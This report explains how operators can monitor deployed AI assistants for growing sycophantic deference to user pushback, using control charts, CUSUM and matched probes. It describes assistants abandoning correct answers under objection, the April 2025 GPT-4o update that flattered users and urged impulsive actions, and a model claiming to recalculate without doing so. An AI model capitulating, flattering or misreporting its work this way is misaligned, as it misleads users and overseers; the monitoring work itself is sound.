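# Detecting growing deference to user pushback in deployed AI assistants: sequential monitoring methods

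## What it means for deference to drift, and why repeated testing is not enough

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies run as products for the public. Users often object to an answer, and the assistant sometimes drops a correct answer just because the user objected. Researchers call this a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to please its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Most tests for it examine one fixed version of a model. After the test, the company updates the model or edits its instructions, and different people start to use it, so an assistant that stood by its answers in January may give them up more easily by June.

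Engineers in industrial quality control faced a similar problem in the 1920s and 1930s. They wanted to know as early as possible when a production line had gone out of adjustment, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the first detection methods to their work. The field is now called statistical process control or change-point detection. Its methods check measurements as they arrive and raise an alarm when new ones no longer resemble those from an earlier, acceptable period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, reports that statistical process control is now widely used in healthcare and machine learning.

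### Deference, pushback and capitulation

Deference is an assistant's tendency to move towards the user's stated view for reasons other than evidence or argument. Pushback is a user message that disputes or rejects the assistant's previous answer. Monitoring needs to track how the assistant responds to pushback and whether that response was right.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant for its customers. A customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and naproxen together. The assistant says no, because both belong to the same class of painkiller and taking both raises the risk of stomach bleeding. The customer writes, "I'm pretty sure that's fine," and the assistant replies that on reflection it should be all right. This is capitulation, which means giving up a correct or well-supported answer when a user pushes back without a good reason.

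Another customer asks whether paracetamol brings down swelling. The assistant says it does, the customer writes "That's wrong", and the assistant then explains that paracetamol eases pain and fever but does little for swelling. This is a warranted correction even though the customer gave no argument, because the first answer was false. A third customer has a headache, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen. The customer objects that this can't be right for someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and the assistant withdraws the suggestion. This is also a warranted correction, because the customer gave a good reason against the first answer, even though that answer was reasonable.

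Deference can also occur without any pushback. If a customer opens with "antibiotics clear up colds, don't they?" and the assistant agrees, it has deferred without capitulating. Capitulation is the form of deference that is easiest to see in a transcript, because there is one answer before the user's objection and another after it.

A monitor that only counts changed answers will give misleading results. *RAudit* (2026) challenged language models on their reasoning. Of 5,996 cases, 120 went from right to wrong and 95 went from wrong to right. The models had started with 5,666 right answers and 330 wrong ones, so the challenges changed about 2% of the right answers and corrected about 29% of the wrong ones. The challenges still did more harm than good in total because right answers were much more common. Since wrong answers changed more often, an update that made an assistant's first answers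 worse would lead users to see more changed answers even if its deference had not grown.

### How deference can change after release

Deference does not necessarily increase. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate chatbots for flattery and for agreement with the user, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the model families it measured were already sycophantic before post-training (the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), and that post-training can increase or decrease sycophancy. It is therefore hard to predict whether an update will make an assistant more or less deferential.

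Deference can change most directly when a provider puts new weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, under an old name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The name "GPT-5 Instant" likewise covered one model in August 2025 and an updated one from 3 October, as OpenAI noted when it compared the two. Outsiders often cannot predict such changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) two months apart and found a complete reversal in behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight of them. Its method reacts to any shift in a model's output and does not show whether deference has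 changed.

An operator can also change behaviour without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of every conversation. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) published the wording before and after an emergency edit that replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison added that OpenAI later ruled out the old phrase as the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but weaker in effect than changes in post-training.

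Memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, is a less certain cause of growing deference. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Reasoning settings control how long a model works on a problem before it answers and how much of that work it keeps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding assistant in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a system-prompt line to make answers shorter. Users complained of worse coding. The episode concerned code quality, and nobody reported on deference, but it shows how much an assistant's behaviour depends on settings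 outside the weights.

The last route is a change in the user mix, with no change to the product. The user mix is the composition of users, topics and ways of objecting in a period's traffic. OpenAI said in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. In *RAudit*, polite challenges turned 88 right answers wrong, while strongly worded ones turned 32. If real users have the same effect, an unchanged model would capitulate more often as its users became more polite.

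### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this growth is an update to OpenAI's GPT‑4o. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it probably made the shift larger. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback.

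The model went through several checks before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but OpenAI later concluded that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behaviour. Safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But all of these measures reflect approval, and a model that agrees with people more will tend to earn approval. Similar clicks had also helped to train the model, so the A/B test was poorly suited to revealing the effects of that training.

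Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. The company weighed these reports against the good numbers and launched.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. For the next two days OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls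 back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The behavior OpenAI describes is broader than capitulation, and OpenAI published no figure for how often the model gave up correct answers. The quick response also makes the method look better than it is. OpenAI needed only a weekend because the change was large, sudden and obvious to users. The changes to Anthropic's coding assistant were subtler. The lower reasoning effort stayed in place for almost five weeks, and Anthropic writes that the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal evaluations also did not reproduce the problems at first.

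### Why a daily test makes a poor monitor

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. An evaluation at launch cannot catch deference that grows later because of memory or a new mix of users, so the natural next step is to repeat it every day. The pharmacy chain might run the same scripted conversations each morning and use a significance test to check whether that day's capitulation rate is higher than the baseline. The baseline is the rate and its variability during a reference period that the chain judged acceptable.

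At the usual 5% level, such a test flags a difference on one day in twenty, on average, when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false alarm rate as the reciprocal of the mean time to a false alarm, which here is 20 days. If the days are independent, the chance of 30 days without a false alarm is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The chain therefore has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in its first month, and should expect about 18 in a year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will be slow to act on a real change.

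The chain could require stronger evidence, raising the alarm only when the day's rate is at least three standard errors above the baseline. A standard error is the typical scatter that comes from sampling alone. For an illustrative capitulation rate near 10% and 200 conversations a day, it is about two percentage points. This stricter test would give a false alarm about once every 741 days. But if the true rate rose by one standard error and stayed there, the stricter test would take about 44 days on average to detect the change, compared with about four for the 5% test.

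The problem is that each test considers only one day's data. Halme and Koivunen note that the earliest control charts, which raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits, can be very slow to find small changes because they ignore all earlier measurements. Forty slightly high days in a row are strong evidence of a change, but a daily test never combines them. CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, never letting the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. It finds the same one-standard-error rise in about ten days, with false alarms just as rare.

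Rerunning a test each day on all the data since launch is unreliable if the test was designed to be run only once. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* that naive repeated testing produces more false positives as the number of tests grows. Their alternative works like a series of bets that a model's behaviour differs from that of a stored reference version. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and the test declares a change if the stake reaches 20. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. The researchers tried this method offline, on toxic language and translation quality.

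Halme and Koivunen define the terms statisticians use to compare such rules. Measurements follow one probability distribution until an unknown time, the change point, and a different one from then on. A false alarm is an alarm before the change point. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A good rule has a long average run length and a short detection delay. With one observation a day, the 5% test has an average run length of 20 days and the stricter test 741 days. An operator can't tell from a 5% significance level alone how long the monitor will run before a false alarm or how long a real problem will go unnoticed.

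That textbook picture assumes a step, a change that happens all at once and persists. The GPT-4o update was close to a step, since its rollout took two days. Growth through memory or changes in the user mix would more likely look like a slow ramp. Several small changes can also resemble a ramp. Anthropic's three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. On a ramp, the change point is when the rate starts to move, and for some time afterwards there is very little to detect. Comparing each week with the week before makes detection harder, because the baseline rises along with the rate of deference. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, saw this with simulated agents, where a sudden change crossed a chart's rolling limits and a slow one stayed largely inside them.

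### Deployed models as a process-control problem

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating deployed language models this way. Xie argues that operators should ask after release whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good. The operator records each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, and reduces it to a score for the property of interest. A detection statistic combines the scores so far, and an alarm goes off the first time this statistic exceeds a threshold *b*, which the operator sets to control false alarms under a reference regime. An alarm may lead to human review, a fallback or the suspension of a feature.

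Xie also identifies a difficulty that was milder in factories. Users adapt to earlier answers, and those answers become part of the context for later ones, so successive scores are not independent. Calculations like the one that gave 20 days are therefore only approximate. Xie's is a position paper with no data. It gives examples of things to monitor, such as hallucination rates, refusal behaviour and fairness, and leaves the choice of score to the operator.

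As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a chart of this kind for deference in live traffic. The "real-time sycophancy monitoring" in *MONICA* (2025) reads a model's internal activations while it reasons, and does not follow a rate over weeks. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) did run CUSUM and four other detectors on language models, in scripted dialogues of 100 turns, to test whether measures of reasoning quality give warning before accuracy collapses. None did so reliably across models, partly because a single dialogue had too little data to reveal anything but very large drops.

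Even one-off field measurements of sycophancy are rare. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomised trial of an agent that guides people through reflection, measured sycophancy in the agent's real conversations and reports no known earlier field measurement for such agents. The closest measurement for a general assistant is in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. OpenAI scored a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and found sycophancy less prevalent with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. That was a single comparison between two models. Repeating the measurement every day on the model in service would produce the series of points that a chart needs.

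## Turning deference into a number that can be charted

A control chart needs a number for each day. Nobody can measure deference directly, but the pharmacy chain can measure how often its assistant gives up a correct answer when a scripted customer objects. To do this, the chain gets an answer, objects to it, grades the answer that follows, and runs the same conversation again without the objection.

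### Building the measure

The assistant first answers a question with no hint of what the customer believes, and a person or another model marks the answer right or wrong. Skipping this step makes weak models look more deferential than they are. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student work in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, with a message from the student insisting it was wrong. The raw scores also counted problems that a model could not solve on its own, so they overstated sycophancy in the weaker models. The clearest evidence of sycophancy came from cases in which a model had solved the problem alone and then rejected a correct solution under pressure.

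Next, the customer sends one fixed line that disputes the answer and gives no reason. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used four kinds of line: plain doubt, an appeal to an expert or source, an expression of distress, and an appeal to what other people think. They wrote five wordings of each and used a fixed rule to assign one wording to each question, so all eight models received the same objection to the same question. A daily monitor needs such a rule too, because if the chain drew wordings at random each morning, a run of harsh ones could look like a change in the assistant.

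The grader then labels the second answer by what the assistant finally commits to. Searching the text for the right answer does not work, because an assistant can mention that answer while dropping it, as in "it's not Mars, it's Venus". In Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the source of that example, text matching understated capitulation by about 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. The assistant may hold a right first answer, reverse it by committing to a wrong one, or withdraw it without committing to anything. Reversals and withdrawals both count here as abandoning the answer.

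Some answers would change even without pushback, because language models choose their words partly at random and a second request can be enough to shift a shaky answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, account for this with a matched control in their measuring instrument, SycoLens. It replays a conversation up to the assistant's answer, adds the user's objection and a request to state a final answer, and records the result. The control replay deletes the objection and leaves every other character in place. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, include a neutral message, "Please give your final answer," that can serve the same purpose.

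Suppose the chain has 200 questions that its assistant answered correctly, and follows each answer once with an objection and once with a neutral request. The counts below are illustrative, but the gap between the two rows is consistent with published figures. The firmer objections in SycoLens moved the average model by 7.5 to 8.8 points.

| Second message | Held | Reversed | Withdrew | Abandoned in total |
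|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without a reason | 180 | 15 | 5 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Neutral request | 196 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 200 (2%) |

Pushback sensitivity is the difference between the two abandonment rates:

*S* = *A*ₚ/*N*ₚ − *A*ₙ/*N*ₙ

*A* is the number of abandoned answers and *N* is the number of correct first answers. *p* marks the pushback row and *n* marks the neutral row. For the chain, *S* = 20/200 − 4/200, or 8 percentage points.

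The subtraction matters when an update makes an assistant more erratic. Suppose the two rates rise to 16% and 8%. The assistant now abandons 60% more answers after an objection, but *S* is still 8 points, so the objection has no more effect than before. Huang and Zhang found that, without any objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems, while three other models changed about 1% or fewer. Subtracting the neutral rate makes the measurement somewhat less precise. If the two runs are independent, the standard error in the example grows from 2.1 points for the pushback rate alone to 2.3 for the difference. The chain should also track the neutral rate itself, because erratic answers affect customers even when they don't object.

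### What a single flip rate mixes together

Many benchmarks report only a flip rate, the share of answers that change after pushback. SycoLens examines what contributes to that rate. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used 240 short moral stories, which they assumed had no right answer, and arithmetic questions, where they could tell whether a changed answer was a correction or a capitulation.

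A flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. On the arithmetic, two models changed many answers for quite different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem when the user disagreed. Faced with a fairly confident opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any working, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. In one transcript, Haiku says it is recalculating carefully but shows no calculation and gives a new wrong answer.

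The rate also depends on how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate this firmness from the user's influence in open models, whose internal probabilities are visible. They measure firmness by the gap, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the answer the user suggests. They measure influence by the push, which is the amount by which the user's message shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

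Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the user's wrong answer 5%. The right answer is 18 times as likely, so the gap, measured as the natural log of that ratio, is about 2.9. A message with a push of 2 does not change the model's answer. If an update raises the push to 2.8, the model has become more deferential but still keeps its answer, and a chart of flips on similar questions would stay flat. A low flip rate may therefore only mean that the gaps are large. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increased a model's lead over its second choice by a factor of two to twenty. Larger leads also make the model's wrong answers harder to correct.

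Operators of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, but they can ask the same question many times. Huang and Zhang asked each model 21 times for a verdict on each moral story. If the verdicts split, the story lay near that model's decision boundary. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved verdicts about 40 points more on these stories than on those with unanimous verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten near-boundary stories, compared with 25.5 across all stories. But stories with unanimous verdicts were so much more common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the models whose verdicts moved most.

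The rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the chain's assistant holds 175 of its 200 right answers firmly and abandons 5% of them, and the other 25 are shaky and it abandons 45% of those, the total is the 20 abandoned answers in the table. Replacing 25 firm questions with shaky ones would raise the expected count to 30, or 15%, with no change in the assistant. A fixed list of questions only partly prevents this. An update that gets more hard questions right on the first try will add shaky answers to the count, so capitulation can seem to grow because the assistant has improved. The chain can guard against this by computing separate rates for firm and shaky questions and combining them with fixed weights. It also needs a fair number of shaky questions, because growing deference will show there first.

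### Opposing opinions and bare challenges

SycoLens uses two types of objection. In one, the user states the opposite view, for example by saying they are fairly confident that an action the model called acceptable was wrong. In the other, the user only challenges the answer, as in "I don't think your answer is right."

Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how far each line moved them and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.82 among rankings for opposing opinions of different strengths and 0.88 among rankings for civil challenges. The average correlation between opinion rankings and challenge rankings was −0.01. The same separation appeared in a second round with new stories and wordings.

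GPT-5 mini, for instance, moved 38 points under the fairly confident opinion and 5 under the mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 points under the opinion and 22 under the challenge. If the pharmacy chain switched its assistant from GPT-5 mini to Haiku, an equal-weight average would fall from about 21 points to 17. The new assistant would look less deferential by that average, even though customers who merely say they doubt the answer would move it more than four times as much as they moved GPT-5 mini.

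This separation depends partly on the reply format. It appeared when models replied freely and ended with a verdict, but with yes-or-no questions the agreement between the families rose to between 0.34 and 0.65. Pressure also pushed models towards the word "no", even when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped. It would be better for the chain to let the assistant answer in its own words and then grade the reply.

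An audit of an older benchmark comes closer to explaining why the two families differ. SycEval (2025) challenges a model with four increasingly strong objections, either before or after it answers. It reported that objections made before the answer caused more capitulation, and attributed this to timing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that at the two weakest levels, only the early objections named an alternative answer, so it added late objections that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that adopted it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When early and late objections were matched on whether they named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests.

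Gupta and colleagues also tested the instruction to reply concisely, which SycEval attaches to the objection. When they moved it into the original question, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 42.8% of its right answers instead of 54.7%, and its rate of correcting wrong ones barely changed. The move had no effect on Qwen3-4B. The audit covered only small, open models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current commercial assistants.

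A monitor compares an assistant with its own past under one script, which cancels many such quirks. But an edit to the script would show up on the chart as a change point, so every part of it should stay fixed, including instructions about format. Even then, the same instruction affects different models differently, so after a model swap, part of the movement on the chart may come from how the new model handles that instruction. The safest probe therefore has no formatting instruction.

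Training studies also give some reason to treat different kinds of deference separately. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (models saved at different stages of training) from five model families. Models with only pretraining already tended to agree with a claim placed in the question. They mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. This increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations.

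*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) disagrees about the raw models. Using SycEval's objections, it found that raw models gave up 59% to 78% of their right answers, more than the finished versions did. The objections may account for much of the difference between the studies, since SycEval's stronger ones name an answer and cite invented sources. In both studies, models already capitulated often before they were trained on people's preferences between answers. An operator should therefore not assume that an update is harmless just because it used no user feedback.

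### How an average hides a change

In Aamir and Bin Adil's study of two small models, the overall reversal rates were similar across four kinds of pushback, with Qwen2.5-1.5B reversing 41.8% of its right answers and Llama-3.2-1B reversing 43.1%. But plain doubt reversed 49.7% of Qwen's right answers and 37.8% of Llama's, while distress reversed 37.7% of Qwen's and 52.4% of Llama's. When Aamir and Bin Adil later tried several wordings of each kind of pushback, they found that the Llama-1B result had depended on the exact sentence, but the same contrast between the two families appeared in larger models.

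The same thing can happen over time. Suppose 40 of the chain's 200 daily conversations use an opposing opinion and 160 a bare challenge, and the assistant capitulates in 10% of each. An update then doubles the capitulation rate for opposing opinions and leaves the rate for bare challenges unchanged. The daily count of capitulations rises from 20 to 24, and the overall rate from 10% to 12%. That rise is slightly less than one standard error, which is 2.1 points for 200 conversations, so on most days nobody would notice it. In a separate series for opposing opinions, the rate rises from 10% to 20%. With only 40 conversations, the standard error is larger, at 4.7 points, but the rise is still more than two standard errors.

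Separate series are worse at detecting a general rise. If capitulation rose by four percentage points in both kinds of conversation, the overall rate would move by almost two standard errors and the series for opposing opinions by less than one. The chain can improve its chance of detecting a jump in that series by splitting the 200 conversations evenly. With 100 of each kind, the jump from 10% to 20% would be more than three standard errors in its own series.

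### Why capitulation needs a second chart beside it

A team that sees capitulation rise will try to reduce it, and one way is to make the assistant resist all pushback, even when the user is right. A chart that tracks only capitulation would show this as an improvement.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show that deferring to users is closely tied to accepting suggestions from trustworthy sources. They gave each of four commercial models answers that conflicted with its own and attributed them either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. The model had initially got half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Measuring only capitulation would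 make Opus look much better than Sonnet and would miss that it also accepted far fewer suggestions from good sources, including those that would have corrected it. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user lowered both rates, and the two drops were strongly correlated (0.87).

Training can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured capitulation as the share of right first answers that a model abandoned, and correction as the share of wrong first answers that it fixed when given evidence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to stand by right answers on a fact-checking dataset, capitulation fell by 33 points and correction by 49 to 54, depending on how they presented the evidence. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. Training for both goals improved both rates on three of the four datasets for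 that model, though results for the other models were mixed.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) provides the counterevidence. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks with an assistant over ten turns, and it scores resistance to empty pressure and updating on good reasons as separate rules. Under an ordinary system prompt, eight current models gave in to empty pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average. A prompt that put accuracy first cut this to 5%. No model broke the rule on updating in any of the 16 runs. As far as the benchmark's grader recorded, then, these assistants did not turn stubborn in the sense that Ma and colleagues measured, but they did become cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, failed to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves in 42% of the scenarios that tested for it, up from 5.5%.

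The studies are hard to compare directly because Ma and colleagues retrained small models, Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and FIGS used newer models and longer conversations. A fix for capitulation can make an assistant stubborn. Stubbornness is worth measuring because it is uncertain how often it occurs in a current assistant.

FIGS also shows that measures can count justified changes of answer as deference. Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval on 400 questions and had a recent model grade the answers. SycEval's rules flagged 40 exchanges as sycophantic. In nine of these, the assistant had properly corrected a wrong answer after a challenge, and in another eleven it had kept a correct answer that the grading model misread. They also used SYCON Bench, which counts changes of position, to score 55 scenarios in which the user supplies valid new evidence partway through.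 It recorded a change in 25 of them, and in 14 of those the FIGS grader found nothing wrong with the assistant's behaviour.

The measured rate also depends on the script, so a rate near zero on one short script does not mean that an assistant is free of deference. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict twice in 24,000 SycoLens replays of its first answers, but it failed 27% of the FIGS scenarios for sycophancy, which are longer and also cover flattery and one-sided use of evidence.

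### Measuring warranted correction

A correction probe measures how often the assistant puts right its wrong first answers. The customer's message has to contain a real reason to change the answer, such as a line from the package leaflet. If it only names the right answer, obedience can look like good judgement, and an assistant that agreed with everyone would get a perfect score. In a test by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when the user simply objected, and 78% when the user also named the right answer, still without giving a reason.

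The other problem is a shortage of wrong answers. If the assistant gets 95% of 200 questions right, there are only ten wrong answers to correct. At an illustrative correction rate of 80%, close to what Ma and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on two of their datasets, the standard error would be almost 13 percentage points.

The chain can get around the shortage by writing probes about customers like the one on warfarin, whose new information makes a reasonable first suggestion unsafe. These probes don't require the assistant to make a mistake first, so the chain can write as many as it needs. With 100 a day, the standard error falls to 4 points. The chain needs to check that the added fact in each probe changes the right answer. In the FIGS scenarios with new evidence, the assistant's first answer was often already correct, so there was nothing to update.

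Merging the two measures into a single score would be a mistake. Suppose the assistant starts with 200 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It keeps 180 of the right ones under pushback that contains no evidence, and corrects 16 of the wrong ones when given evidence, so it ends with 196 right answers out of 220. After a fix, it keeps 192 and corrects only 10. The total rises to 202 even though the correction rate drops from 80% to 50%, because the assistant starts with ten times as many right answers as wrong ones.

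On separate charts of capitulation and correction rates, the same fix shows up as a fall in both, which suggests stubbornness. A rise in both suggests that the assistant has become easier to sway, whether or not the user gives a good reason. If capitulation rises while correction falls, the assistant has become worse at telling a good reason from a bare objection, and making it more or less firm would not solve that.

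### Which counts to combine

The chain should chart capitulation and warranted correction separately, and split the capitulation chart into one series for opposing opinions and one for bare challenges. A fixed-weight average of those two series is also worth plotting because it reveals a general rise sooner.

Splitting the results further adds false alarms, because each extra series brings its own. Three independent series that each give a false alarm every 741 days would together give one about every 247 days. Different wordings within a family can therefore share a series. So can different degrees of confidence, since the SycoLens models ranked in much the same order at each one. The mix of wordings and degrees of confidence has to stay the same from day to day. The chain should still store the result for each wording, so that staff can look for the source of a rise after an alarm.

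Reversals and withdrawals can also be counted in one series, because either way the customer loses a right answer, but the chain should still record them separately. In Aamir and Bin Adil's study of two small models, an appeal to what other people think reversed 74 of Llama's 164 answers, while plain doubt reversed 62. With withdrawals included, plain doubt had the higher total, 86 against 80. If an update turned withdrawals into reversals, the combined total would stay the same, but wrongly telling a customer that two painkillers are safe together is more dangerous than telling them to ask a pharmacist.

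Sympathy and apology belong in neither count, because an assistant can say it understands a customer's frustration and still keep its answer. Replies that respond only to the objection, without withdrawing the answer, need their own label. Aamir and Bin Adil checked the replies their grader had marked as committing to no answer and found that between 50% and 99% were of this kind, depending on the model. Objections that did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider produced more of these replies, so each objection in the chain should end with a request for a final answer.

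## Choosing the data: fixed probes, live conversations or user feedback

The pharmacy chain now knows what to count, but it still has to choose its data. It can write its own test conversations and run them every morning, grade a sample of real conversations between customers and the assistant, or skip the grading and track customers' ratings and complaints. Growing deference might show up in any of these, but other changes can look just like it, and which changes do so depends on the source.

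### What a change in the probes means

A probe is a fixed, scripted test conversation that the chain runs on the deployed system at regular intervals. If the assistant abandons about 20 correct answers a day in March and about 35 in June, a change in the customers cannot explain the rise, because the probes use the same questions and objections throughout. If the grader has not changed either, the cause is in the system.

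Even then, the chain may give a wrong picture of what has changed. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether 17,077 is a prime number. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. Its behaviour had changed on certain prompts, and it needed slightly different ones to show the same ability. Because 17,077 is prime, a model would score 100% if it called every number prime and zero if it called none prime. Switching from the first habit to the second would look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

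The chain's probes could mislead in the same way. If the right answer is always "no, that isn't safe", an update that makes the assistant more cautious overall will lower the capitulation rate, even if the assistant defers as readily as before. For about half of the questions, the right answer should therefore be that something is safe, and the scripted customer should insist that it is dangerous.

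### The ChatGPT-5 reversal

Kirgis and colleagues report one of the largest changes found with a fixed set of scripts. They compared ChatGPT-5 conversations from mid-August and early October 2025, all collected through the same endpoint. In each of 14 scenarios, another language model played the user for 20 turns. Some of these simulated users were drawn to conspiracy theories, and others showed early signs of mania. GPT-5 graded the replies for negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for positive ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones roughly ten to one in August, but by October the positive ones led by a similar order of magnitude.

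The August results came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and the Princeton-led audit team ran the October round using much of SpiralBench's code, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. SpiralBench's creator co-authored the audit, which makes a large mismatch between the rounds less likely. But nobody reran an unchanged ChatGPT-5 to measure how much its scores vary by chance. They could vary a lot, because each reply affects what the simulated user says next, and an early difference can grow over 20 turns.

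ChatGPT-4o provides a partial control. It scored about the same in both rounds, so a difference in the code, the grader or the simulated user probably did not cause the whole reversal. But human graders in October scored its negative behaviours more than 40 times as high as its positive ones, and a small change in the test might not show in a model with such lopsided scores. The same graders scored ChatGPT-5's positive behaviours only about 2.6 times as high as its negative ones that month, so the direction of the reversal is more certain than its size.

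A model update is also a likely cause. According to OpenAI's documentation, this endpoint uses whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, and OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October. ChatGPT-5 probably did change, but two rounds are too few to tell when it changed or how much of the swing was noise. Testing every day is the obvious remedy, so Kirgis and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ the next day. The chain should also request a dated version of the model, if its provider offers one, so that the model does not change without warning.

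The chain's probes should go through the same app that its customers use, with the same system prompt and filters, because the audit found that models behaved differently through the endpoint than in the ordinary chat interface. ChatGPT-4o's score for negative behaviour was nearly twice as high through the endpoint, and the model referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in the chat interface. For ChatGPT-5 the differences were smaller, and negative behaviour was slightly more common in the chat interface.

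### Detecting that the model has changed at all

Checking whether a provider has changed its model can cost much less than running 200 graded conversations a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. Each endpoint also returned log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely first tokens.

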